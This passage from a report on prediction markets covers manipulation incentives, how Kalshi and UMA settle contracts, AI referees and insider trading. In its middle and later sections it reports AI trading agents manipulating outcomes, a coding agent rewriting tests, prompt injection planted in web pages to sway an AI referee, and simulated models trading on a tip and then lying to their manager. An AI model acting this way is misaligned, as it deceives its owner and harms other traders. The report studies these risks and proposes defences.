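Suppose a company pays an employee $1 minus the Brier score of their forecast. An employee who puts the chance of an on-time release at 10% gets 19 cents if the release is on time and 99 cents if it isn't, so sabotage could earn them 80 cents. Adding a $1 bonus for an on-time release raises the first payment to $1.19 and leaves the second at 99 cents. With this bonus, no forecast makes a late release pay more than an on-time one. Honest forecasting still maximizes the employee's expected pay, because the size of the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast.

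The drawback is the cost, since every employee who could do harm needs a bonus. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) identifies all the proper scoring rules that never reward undesirable actions. It also shows that, with n participants, any mechanism with this protection costs, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as one without it. The paper finds a similar overpayment when the mechanism's designer is unsure what the company wants, or when participants can take only certain actions.

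A public exchange can't easily use this solution. Its traders pay each other, so there is no sponsor to fund the bonuses. Some outcomes, such as a terrorist attack, are plainly undesirable, but people disagree about which candidate should win an election.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster can also affect an event by publishing a forecast. If a newspaper's AI predicts a bank run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to study whether scoring rules still reward honesty when a forecast can affect the outcome. Most research on scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no such influence, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out.

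Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast honest if it still matches the forecaster's belief after publication. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only honest forecast doesn't have the best expected score. Under fairly mild conditions, this is the usual result.

For example, suppose a forecaster is rewarded for a low Brier score. Publishing a forecast of 80% leaves the true chance at 80%, and each extra 10 points in the forecast raises the true chance by 2 points. The honest forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.160. If the forecaster publishes 90% instead, the true chance rises to only 82%, so the forecast is eight points too high, but the expected score improves to 0.154.

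Under the Brier score, a forecaster gains by pushing the event's probability away from 50%, because extreme probabilities are easier to forecast well. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the opposing traders push it towards 50%. The direction of the distortion therefore depends on how the market or company rewards forecasters.

For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. The rule is impractical because its rewards vary enormously. They note that it might have to offer a person millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% but only a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the smallest achievable error grows at least in proportion to it. *Scoring Rules for Performative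 Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a narrower model with only two outcomes.

Markets have an advantage over a single forecaster when each trader has little weight in the market. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the equilibrium price is then close to an honest forecast. Thousands of copies of one AI agent working for the same owner might not meet that condition, because together they could act as one large trader.

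The result also covers only influence exerted through the forecast itself. A trader too small to move the price can still hold 50,000 contracts in a deep market and know someone who can influence the event.

### Agents that can post, write to people and buy services

An AI trading agent told to maximise profit faces the same inequality as a human trader. The agents in Prediction Arena could search the web, trade and write notes, so they had little means of changing an event. An agent that can also post online, send emails and spend money has many more options. It could ask an official to bring forward an announcement, organise complaints about a planned decision or pay for activity that lifts a song up a chart.

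Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* argues that traders could profit from using bots to inflate figures for songs, streamers, games or AI models. The platform that publishes the ranking might not know that a contract depends on it. Castle is a security company with a commercial interest in such warnings, but its argument follows directly from the inequality. Fake activity is often cheap, and a small difference can change a ranking.

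Agents also make small manipulations worthwhile. Suppose an agent holds 500 contracts in each of 1,000 markets, and that one well-chosen message per market raises its chance of winning there by one percentage point. Each message adds only $5 to its expected winnings, so a person probably wouldn't bother to write it. An agent could send all 1,000 for a few dollars and add $5,000 in total. The one-point effect is an assumption, and many messages might do nothing.

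An agent may also leave out costs that its owner would count. Suppose spending $500 on fake activity adds $2,000 to the expected payout but carries a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine for the owner. The owner would lose $3,500 on average, but an agent that counts only its trading account balance would calculate a gain of $1,500.

### Whether agents would take harmful routes to profit

Developers train AI models to avoid harming people, so an agent might refuse a profitable manipulation. There is no confirmed betting case, so the evidence has to come from other tasks.

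In Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment, language models told to maximise long-run profit kept prices above the competitive level at their customers' expense, although nobody had told them to do this or suggested that they cooperate. The models could increase their profit only through the prices they set, so the experiment didn't test whether they would deceive or threaten anyone.

AI agents are also known for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended. For example, a coding agent might change the tests its program has to pass instead of fixing the program.

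Outcome manipulation resembles reward hacking because it raises a trading agent's profit without improving its forecasts. If several agents share notes, one that finds a way to influence events could pass the method on to the rest. Agents that see only public trading records have less to copy, since those records identify the winning account but not how it won. Cheating on a task is weak evidence of how readily agents would bribe or threaten a stranger, because it is less extreme.

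An owner can reduce the risk by withholding the tools an agent would need to change an outcome. An agent that can only search and trade can't email a journalist or buy fake activity, even if it calculates that doing so would be profitable. The owner also needs to hide the agent's positions from other agents that have those tools. These precautions aren't enough for contracts on asset prices, because an agent that can trade Bitcoin as well as event contracts already has the means to change the outcome of a contract on Bitcoin's price.

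## Who decides the result, and how that decision can be swayed

An event contract pays according to a ruling on the event, and that ruling can differ from what actually happened. In January 2026, traders on Kalshi bet on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call. The executive pronounced it "Warner Brothers", so Kalshi ruled the answer No, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*. A trader who can sway the ruling therefore doesn't need to change the event. Kalshi's own staff make its rulings. On Polymarket's crypto venue, holders of a crypto token vote on disputed results, and many of them also trade there. AI models could take over some of this work, but in tests they have disagreed with the official result at least 10% of the time.

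### How Kalshi reaches a ruling

A Kalshi contract can name more than one settlement source. Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME*, the terms for a type of sports contract, lists them in order of priority. The sport's governing body comes first, then the official website or data feed, then broadcasters and news agencies. Corrections that a source makes after the contract expires don't count.

After a contract expires, Kalshi waits for the source's data and applies the contract's written rules. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* says this takes from one hour to more than twelve. Shepstone explains in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* that traders can ask Kalshi to settle, but the request isn't binding. In doubtful cases, Kalshi can refer the result to its Outcome Review Committee, a board committee. If Kalshi decides nobody can determine the result, it can settle at the last traded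 price.

Kalshi and Polymarket settled similar contracts differently after the Super Bowl in February 2026. Both had listed contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the halftime show. She danced on stage and seemed to mouth the lyrics. Kalshi paid 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, while Polymarket paid Yes holders the full dollar. If an arbitrage bot had bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket for a combined 97 cents, expecting a certain dollar, it would have received 26 cents.

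Traders have little recourse against Kalshi's rulings. One complained to the CFTC about the halftime contract and sought about $3,700. According to the law firm Steptoe, the CFTC replied that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks. In January, Kalshi had wrongly graded several contracts on how many games NFL teams would win. It first returned the winners' stakes without winnings, and paid in full only after a newsletter's complaint drew more than a million views. Shepstone found no independent appeal process that would have corrected the error without publicity.

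### How UMA reaches a ruling

Polymarket's crypto venue uses UMA, a system in which anyone can propose a result and anyone can buy voting power. Polymarket's US exchange doesn't use it, and its own staff settle contracts there. The UMA procedure has four steps:

1. Someone proposes a result and posts a $750 bond.
2. Other people have two hours to challenge it by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the contract settles.
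3. A first challenge cancels the proposal, and the system asks for a new one.
4. A second challenge sends the question to a vote, which takes two to four days.

Voters must stake UMA tokens, and each token counts as one vote. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. In December 2026, a contract on whether Bitcoin would move from wallets linked to its inventor reached final review after traders challenged two proposals to resolve it as Yes, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

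Few contracts reach a vote. Polymarket said that 0.21% of its markets had triggered one over twelve months, according to *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). Many of the votes are routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the rules allowed one.

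Hard cases usually depend on how a word is interpreted. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled because traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" deal the contract required, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026).

Polymarket's staff can influence these votes by publishing a clarification of the rules. One $12 million market asked whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. A voter with roughly 10% of the vote announced a Yes vote on the chat server where UMA voters debate, and the price rose as high as 96.5 cents with no fresh news. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled as No. Shepstone cites an analysis that found no case of UMA voters overruling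 a Polymarket clarification.

### The Ukraine minerals vote

In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US minerals deal before April, with about $7 million traded. No qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed Yes as the result, others challenged it, and token holders voted for Yes. One large holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, an estimated 25% of the vote. Polymarket called the episode unprecedented and gave no refunds.

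If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the vote, voters cast about 20 million in total. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, treats 65% as enough to pass a result. That would be about 13 million tokens, so the large holder needed another 8 million from other voters. Some of those voters may have honestly misread the rules. But voters also have a reason to follow a large holder they expect to win, since they lose part of their stake if they end up in the minority. Sealed ballots only partly prevent this, because a large holder can announce its vote in advance, as one did on the Trump–Xi contract.

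Shepstone's account doesn't mention the holder's own bets, but someone could profit by both voting and betting. Suppose a trader owns 5 million UMA tokens, worth $2.55 million at the May 2026 price of 51 cents, and buys 1 million Yes contracts at 10 cents each on an event that hasn't happened. The trader would lose $100,000 if the vote correctly settled on No, and make $900,000 if it falsely settled on Yes.

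UMA's penalty does little to deter this, because it falls on whichever side loses the vote. If the false answer wins, honest voters pay the penalty and the trader gets a share. If the false answer loses and the penalty is 1% of the stake, the trader loses another $25,500. With that penalty, the scheme makes money on average if the chance of winning the vote is above about 12%. The other deterrent is damage to UMA's reputation, which would lower the value of the trader's tokens, but their price would have to fall by 35% to cancel the $900,000 profit.

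Few voters need to cooperate to control a result. *SoK* reports that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of UMA votes and the largest 13 held more than 65%. Shepstone calculates that buying half of all tokens would cost about $22 million, while Polymarket held about $330 million of traders' money. Buying that many tokens would drive up their price, and no single contract holds the whole $330 million, so both factors make an attack less attractive than these figures suggest. However, a manipulator needs fewer than half of all tokens, because unstaked tokens don't vote.

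Voters often have money on the result. Devor reviewed a random sample of 50 disputed contracts and found voters with open bets in 36 of them. Every one of those votes matched the voter's bet. Someone who sincerely thinks the answer is Yes would both bet and vote that way, so the match doesn't prove dishonesty. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said the votes hadn't changed any result. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* found a voter with a stake in only about one dispute in five. Both counts rely on linking wallets to Polymarket accounts, so they would miss anyone who kept their tokens and bets in wallets that aren't visibly connected.

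### How well AI models settle questions

Kalshi already uses AI to check the wording of its contracts. Its co-founder, Luana Lopes Lara, described the system to Bloomberg in June 2026. It is called Harrison and runs on Anthropic's Claude model, according to The Paypers. Harrison searches draft contracts for loopholes, summarises news and suggests contracts to list. Two people reportedly still have to review each new listing, and Kalshi pays a bounty to anyone who spots a flaw. These accounts don't mention Harrison having any role in deciding who gets paid. Kalshi's markets team still makes that decision, though in spring 2026 the company was hiring staff to work on automated settlement of sports contracts.

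Checking a contract's wording may not prevent many disputes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket contracts, half of which traders had disputed. The best model told disputed contracts from undisputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mostly from later events and conflicting reports.

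Models did better at deciding disputes that had already begun. Wen and colleagues asked five models with web search to rule on 259 disputed contracts, and the best matched UMA's result in 89.6% of them. That figure measures agreement with the vote, so a model that correctly answered No on the Ukraine contract would have counted as wrong. The researchers relied on instructions to keep the models from using information that appeared after the vote, so the models may have used some of it.

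*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had settled. For each question, the models received the same search results, with up to ten sources. The best single model agreed with Kalshi 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence agreed 83.4% of the time. Always answering No would have matched Kalshi on 59% of the questions. Letting the models debate lowered agreement to 76%, because some models with the right answer switched to a wrong one that another model had given confidently.

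| Category | Questions | Weighted vote correct | Models disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% | 13.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% | 13.0% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% | 11.7% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% | 24.4% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% | 18.6% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% | 20.0% |

The result for companies suggests that the vote may be unreliable for a contract like the one on company A's release. The vote was wrong on 42% of those questions, yet the models disagreed on only 20%, so all three gave the same wrong answer on at least 22%. Fifty questions is a small sample, and much better models now exist, but a better model can't make up for search results that lack the answer.

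All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. On the remaining questions, their accuracy works out at only about 71%. Kota proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the rest to people.

### Planted text and shared models

Nobody in these tests stood to gain by fooling the models. An AI referee in actual use would have to search the web, where traders can publish pages of their own. Suppose company A opens its new model to a few invited testers on 30 March, and the contract's rules don't say whether this counts as a release. A trader with 50,000 Yes contracts could publish several articles calling it a release. The trader could also hide an instruction in a page telling any AI system that reads it to answer Yes, a technique known as prompt injection. If this raised the chance of a Yes ruling by 10 percentage points,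 it would add $5,000 to the expected payout for very little money. The risk is greatest for obscure events, where a few planted pages could make up most of the evidence.

If a trading agent uses the same model as the referee, it could run the evidence through its own copy, see how the referee is likely to rule, and buy that side even if the ruling is wrong. It could also test planted articles on the copy until one produced the ruling it wanted. If enough agents did this, the price would reflect the referee's expected ruling, including any mistakes, rather than the actual outcome. People checking the result might miss those mistakes if they also relied on that model.

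Using a different model for the check helps less than one might expect. In Kota's test, Meta's model was wrong on about 19% of all questions, but it was wrong on 77% of the questions that DeepSeek's model got wrong.

### Making a ruling harder to sway

As with the Paris temperature sensor, requiring several sources to agree would make manipulation harder. Kalshi's ranked list is weaker protection, because a false report from the first source can decide the result alone. The sources also have to be independent, because ten websites that copy one planted article give no more protection than one.

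Dispute windows work only if someone has a reason to use them. A trader who holds 500 contracts and thinks a proposed result is wrong would save at most $500 if a challenge succeeded and lose the $750 bond if it failed. Leaving aside any reward for a successful challenge, the trader would need a better than 60% chance of winning to come out ahead on average. AI could make checking proposed results much cheaper. Kota reports that a bot built for UMA reaches about 90% accuracy at half a cent per question, so it could examine every proposal within the two-hour window and alert a person to the doubtful ones.

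A ban on voting while holding a bet would address the conflict of interest directly, but it could also remove some of the best-informed voters. One prominent UMA figure who admitted to voting on his own bets told the *Wall Street Journal* that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Kalshi has a comparable rule, which bars a source's employees, and anyone else able to influence the outcome, from trading the contract. But Kalshi knows who its customers are, while UMA's voters are mostly anonymous, so a ban there would mainly catch people who didn't use a second wallet.

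Liu and colleagues propose a system that doesn't need to know who holds what. It requires the tokens staked on a vote to be worth at least

r = π / α,

where π is the most that anyone could gain from a false result and α is the share of votes needed to control it. If a false result is worth $900,000 and control takes 65% of the votes, voters must stake about $1.38 million. Anyone who controls the result then has at least $900,000 to lose. After the payout, anyone can appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can take the stakes of those who voted for a false result and use them to compensate the traders who lost out.

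Liu and colleagues simulated the system using Polymarket's records. For 99% of the contracts it accepted, attracting enough voters cost no more than about $120 per contract under their baseline assumptions, and less than $500 when they assumed checking the evidence was expensive. The security proof assumes that someone appeals every false result and that the reviewer always decides correctly. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, so the system offers no way to decide whether an interim agreement with Iran is a "permanent" one.

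## Private information: how agents get it, use it and reveal it

A trader who already knows the result can profit without changing the event or swaying the ruling. Prosecutors allege that a US soldier made about $410,000 on Polymarket by betting on a military operation he had helped to plan. They accuse him of trading on inside information, which is material, nonpublic information that the holder has a duty not to use or pass on. An AI trading agent can come across such information in its owner's files, and in simulations several models have traded on a tip and then lied about it. Trading on a secret also tends to reveal it, because other people can see the price move.

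### How a secret reaches a trading agent

Suppose company A hires a publicity agency for its next launch, and someone at the agency uses one AI assistant for everything, including reading email and trading event contracts. On 27 March a message arrives with the launch date, 30 March, and the assistant raises its estimated probability of a release by the end of the month from 60% to 95%. At 53.75 cents per contract, the stake given by the Kelly formula rises from 13.5% of the account to 89%. Nobody asked the assistant to use the message, but its instructions don't distinguish that email from a press report.

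Agents can also get private information less directly. Michael, Griswold and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a note from the law firm Skadden, warn of "cross-deal contamination". If agents load documents from several confidential deals into one shared store, a model can retrieve or infer one client's secrets while working for another. An agent's own notes could cause a similar problem if it records a private fact without the source and trades on it weeks later.

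As of July 2026, Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model. The evidence on what agents would do with a tip comes from simulations of trading in shares, not event contracts.

### Simulated insider trading

*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the standard test. GPT-4 plays Alpha, a trading system at an invented firm that badly needs a better quarter. A colleague tells Alpha about an unannounced merger and adds that management would not approve of trading on it. GPT-4 bought the shares and left the tip out of its report to its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. It made the trade much less often when its instructions strongly discouraged such behavior.

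GPT-4 is out of date, and later models differ widely. Aithos's *Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior* reports a rerun on seven models available in 2025, with 300 runs for each wording of the scenario. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip. Models from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Qwen often did, and for three of those four, superficial changes to the text raised the share of runs with such trades from 0% to between 70% and 88%. Renaming the firm alone raised Llama 3.3's rate from 43% to 88%.

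The scenario is well known, which may distort the results. In *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, Aithos tried 200 rewordings. Llama 3.3 traded in more than 85% of runs with the published text and about 1% with much shorter versions, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate was zero throughout. Llama may have learned the story, including its ending, from its training data, but the comparison doesn't prove this because a shorter text may also put less pressure on the model. One model's rate on one wording is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real account.

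*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of three. In each team, one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one decided on the trade and reported to the manager. The study tested seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, with 100 runs of each combination.

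| Result | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept lying when asked directly, among those that hid it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Traded, hid it and kept lying, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |
| The same, after general honesty training | 16% | 30% |
| The same, after a further round of training | 6% | 15% |

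Teams did worse almost entirely because they made the trade more often. Once agents had traded, they nearly always lied, whether they worked alone or in a team. In one run, Llama 3.1 reasoned privately that it needed to hide the tip, then told its manager that its algorithms had spotted "strong upward potential". The comparison with single agents is imperfect, however, because the first agent's job included passing on private market signals, which may have made the tip look legitimate to the other two.

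The honesty training contained no examples of insider trading, so the improvement came from more general habits. The improvement also suggests that much of the behavior in these fairly old models is avoidable. Newer models aren't necessarily safe, though. In *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026), 16 recent models acted as company agents, and most chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect the company's profit.

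Critics question whether any of this is deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the test effectively tells the model to play a character, so the model may not believe it is misleading anyone real. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) adds that a randomly sampled answer can be false even when the model gave the truth a higher probability. Shkolnikov therefore measured how strongly two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, leaned towards concealing the tip before they answered.

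The lean towards concealment was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen when the manager didn't already know about the tip. A model that produced false answers at random would show no such difference. But the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov phrased the question, and for one phrasing it almost disappeared in Qwen. Supplying the cover story also raised concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving the models only a motive to hide the tip.

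The dispute matters for understanding what AI models are like, but much less for the person whose account the agent uses. Even if the agent is only playing a ruthless trader, it still buys the contracts and gives its owner a false report.

### What a trade gives away

In the publicity agency example, the contract on company A has stood at 20 cents since it opened. The order book is thin, with 500 contracts for sale at 20 cents, 500 at 24, 1,000 at 30 and 1,000 at 40. The assistant buys all 3,000 for $920. When the company announces the release, the contracts pay $3,000, a profit of $2,080 before fees.

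Meanwhile, everyone can see that the price has doubled without any news. A rival of company A might take this as a hint to bring its own launch forward. How much the rival should infer depends on how often such jumps happen when no release is imminent. Suppose they occur half the time when a release is imminent and 1% of the time when it isn't. A rival who initially put the chance of an imminent release at 20% should now put it at 93%, far above the 40-cent price. If noise traders cause such jumps 10% of the time, the figure is only 56%. A secret is therefore less exposed in a busy, erratic market than in a quiet one.

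Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes a score for how much of the news was already in the price when it broke:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final price − opening price).

If other traders follow the assistant and push the price to 55 cents before the announcement, the score is (55 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 44%. Leaks and good public research can both move a price early, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

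The score also needs an adjustment for deadlines. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts of the form "Will X happen by date Y?", which tend to lose value as days pass without X happening. If the company A contract had drifted down to 10 cents before an insider pushed it to 30, the simple score would be 12.5%, but measured from 10 cents it would be 22%.

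Nechepurenko has a version for such contracts, but it requires a full price history and a precise time for the event. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tested it on 18 markets about the 2026 conflict between the US and Iran, and only one had all the required data.

### Bets placed before military action

The best-documented case is that of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say he worked from 8 December 2025 on the plan to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and had signed nondisclosure agreements. Bloomberg's *Soldier Charged With Using Classified Data to Bet on Maduro* (2026) reports that he opened and funded a Polymarket account around 26 December. He then allegedly made 13 bets that the US would invade or that Maduro would fall by the end of January.

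US forces captured Maduro that month. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) puts the trader's stake at $33,000, and Fortune puts his winnings at $409,881. If he held the contracts until they paid out, he bought them at an average of 7 or 8 cents each.

Prosecutors announced the charges against Van Dyke on 23 April 2026. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* lists unlawful use of confidential government information, theft of nonpublic government information, commodities fraud, wire fraud and an unlawful monetary transaction. Nechepurenko calls the case the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty.

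In other cases, the evidence is the timing of the bets, and no insider has been named. Hours before Iran's October 2024 strike on Israel, six new wallets bought Yes contracts for as little as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million. In *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, Overton and Pan (2026) found that bets on the war spiked an hour before the American strikes began. New accounts also made hundreds of thousands of dollars betting on a ceasefire between the US and Iran on 7 April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The White House then warned its staff not to trade on private information.

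In August, federal authorities were preparing a case against a serviceman who had allegedly made over $1 million on Polymarket, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by NEWSru.co.il (2026). An employee of KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, also reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on audit clients (Tupikova, 2026).

*More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (Gillison, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a larger search for the same pattern by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group. The group searched Polymarket's records for bets of at least $2,500, placed within an hour, on outcomes with odds of 35% or less. It found 152 exceptionally successful wallets in military markets, which together made $8 million and won 97.2% of the time on average.

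The win rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the group picked these wallets partly for winning. If 10,000 accounts each made three unrelated bets at 35% odds, about 430 would win all three by luck. The same caution applies to the similar rate, 98%, that CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) gives for another set of suspected insiders. Opening an account, winning once and disappearing is stronger evidence, though the group accepts that luck could explain some of it. The group's search also missed Van Dyke, who had built his position too slowly to fit the pattern.

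### How common informed trading is

Nechepurenko compares three estimates of informed trading on Polymarket, which differ greatly because they count different things. Mitts and Ofir scored more than 210,000 wallet-market pairs for bet size, timing, profit and one-sidedness, and estimated $143 million in anomalous profit from 2023 to early 2026. That is about 1% of the $13.8 billion that traders exchanged on the venue between 2023 and 2025. The total includes profit from any pair the score flagged, so some of it may have been earned by brilliant analysts.

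Gomez-Cram and colleagues asked instead which accounts were skilled. They replayed each account's history 10,000 times with the same events, amounts and timing, but chose at random whether it bought or sold. If the real profit beat at least 95% of the replays, they called the account a skilled winner. About 3.1% of 1.72 million accounts qualified. Some lucky accounts also pass this test, but 44% of the skilled winners qualified again on a separate set of events, which is stronger evidence of skill. The comparable figure for mutual-fund managers is about 10%.

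This test of skill does not identify the source of a trader's information. Someone who understands basketball statistics passes it as easily as someone with access to military plans. One-time insiders usually don't qualify because the test requires a history of at least ten events.

To find those, Gomez-Cram and colleagues separately flagged 1,950 accounts, about 0.1% of the total, that were new, made large bets on one event and then became inactive. Nobody knows how many of the flags are correct. One probably is, because that account's profit matches the figure in the Van Dyke indictment to the dollar.

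### Copying an agent and identifying its owner

That match also shows how public trades can expose the person behind an account. A Polymarket wallet has no name on it, but once an indictment or a boastful post mentions an exact profit, anyone can search the public trading records for that figure. Investigators can combine those records with nonpublic information. Ars Technica's *The US is betting on AI to catch insider trading* (2026) reports that the CFTC feeds trading data into AI tools to help it decide where to investigate and whom to subpoena.

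The same records let other traders copy a successful account. Gillison reports that when one of the suspicious wallets bet on US military action hours before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, a bot followed with $200,000 and a large trader with $100,000. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective saw similar bursts of trading before the February 2026 strikes on Tehran. The followers may have reacted to the same rumours independently, but many had never made such a long-shot bet. Copying public trades is legal. Kalshi's published trades don't identify accounts, so a copier there can follow a price jump but not a particular trader.

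Copying can be expensive for the agent being copied. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a release at 60% and wants 2,000 contracts at 52 cents. After it buys 500, copiers push the ask up to 58 cents. Each further contract now costs 59.7 cents including the fee, so the expected profit per contract falls from 6.25 cents to 0.3. The agent loses about $89 in expected profit on the remaining 1,500 contracts. It could spread its orders over several days or hide them among other trades, but buying more slowly risks missing the price. It could also exploit its followers by buying contracts it doesn't want and selling them after copiers raise the price, which would be price manipulation.

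It is less certain how much else an agent's trades reveal. An agent that follows a fixed rule trades in a regular pattern that a patient observer can work out. Quirks in an agent's input can show in its trades too. For example, a three-asset list skewed the choices of Barton and colleagues' crypto agents. An outsider could also run several language models on the day's news and see which model's forecasts best matched the trades. None of the Polymarket studies recovered an agent's prompt or identified its model, so the risk that trades reveal either one remains only plausible.

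### Whether insiders help a prediction market

The economist Robin Hanson and others argue that insiders' trades make prices more accurate. In the example, the assistant's purchase raised the price from 20 cents to 40, closer to the correct price of nearly $1. Anyone who relied on the price was then better informed, and the trader's profit was in effect a fee for the information.

Some evidence from Polymarket fits this view. Gomez-Cram and colleagues found that the orders of skilled winners predicted both the next price change and the final result. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), an archive of trades from 2022 to 2026, shows smaller forecast errors in markets with wider spreads. It attributes this to niche markets attracting informed specialists instead of casual bettors, though some niche questions may just be easier to forecast. Neither result distinguishes traders who used stolen information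 from those who did careful research.

An insider who waits until an hour before the event improves the price for only that hour, or 0.14% of the life of a month-long contract. *ForesightFlow* (2026) argues, by contrast, that informed orders matter most when they arrive just as people are relying on the price to coordinate. Both can be true of a military raid, but an hour's accurate warning is valuable mainly to the people the raid is aimed at. David Szakonyi of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective told Gillison that "it would be naive to think foreign-intelligence agencies aren't monitoring these markets."

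Critics also object that insiders take money from other traders. Whoever sold the assistant its 3,000 contracts lost the $2,080 it gained. Those sellers would have lost just as much to a buyer who had worked out the date from job adverts, so the loss alone doesn't make insider trading worse than research. But sellers who lose to a better researcher can improve their own research, which won't protect them from someone who has seen a classified order.

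Market makers who expect more insiders quote wider spreads or leave, which reduces liquidity. Traders without inside information then find it harder to profit from research, so they do less of it. Insiders can therefore make the price more accurate in the final hours but less accurate in the weeks before, when a forecast would have been more useful. The Polymarket studies don't measure this trade-off.

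The case for letting insiders trade is strongest when the secret is harmless and the trade comes early, as when an employee knows that a project is running late. An employer who wants that forecast can permit the trade. In markets on military operations, insider trades improve accuracy only slightly and late, and they could cause soldiers' deaths. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective concludes that identity checks and withheld payouts won't be enough, and that exchanges should drop the markets where secrets are most valuable.

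### Keeping secrets out of an agent's trades

An owner's most dependable protection is to run the trading agent where it can't reach confidential data, under a separate account without access to email, code or shared files. Its notes should stay separate from those of other agents. Michael and colleagues suggest that firms also divide data by client or deal, and require approval before a model uses sensitive data for research or trading. They also suggest controlling which employees can question a model that has already read such data. A firm also needs an inventory of its restricted data that lists the source, the terms of use and the date received. The date matters because old information is less likely to be material.

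Telling the agent not to use inside information is a weaker safeguard. In tests by Onyame and colleagues, teams whose instructions stressed ethical conduct still traded on the tip and kept lying about it in 80% of runs when the firm's survival was at stake.

A restricted list, which names the contracts an agent may not trade, works better if the program that sends the orders enforces it. But the list itself can reveal private information. If a law firm adds "Will company B be sold this year?" to its list, everyone who can read the list has reason to suspect a deal. An agent that has quoted prices on company B for months and suddenly stops gives the same hint to the whole market. The firm can avoid both problems by barring its agents from all merger contracts from the start. A broad enough ban also covers related contracts, such as one on whether company B's chief executive will leave.

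Logs should record every message, file and web page the agent read before each trade, with the time. The agent's own explanation isn't enough, because the false reports in the simulations read like ordinary market analysis. With a full record, the publicity agency could find the email of 27 March that prompted the purchase. The log would also show if a person had typed the launch date into the agent's instructions, which no barrier between systems would prevent.

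## Which contracts US rules allow and what exchanges must police

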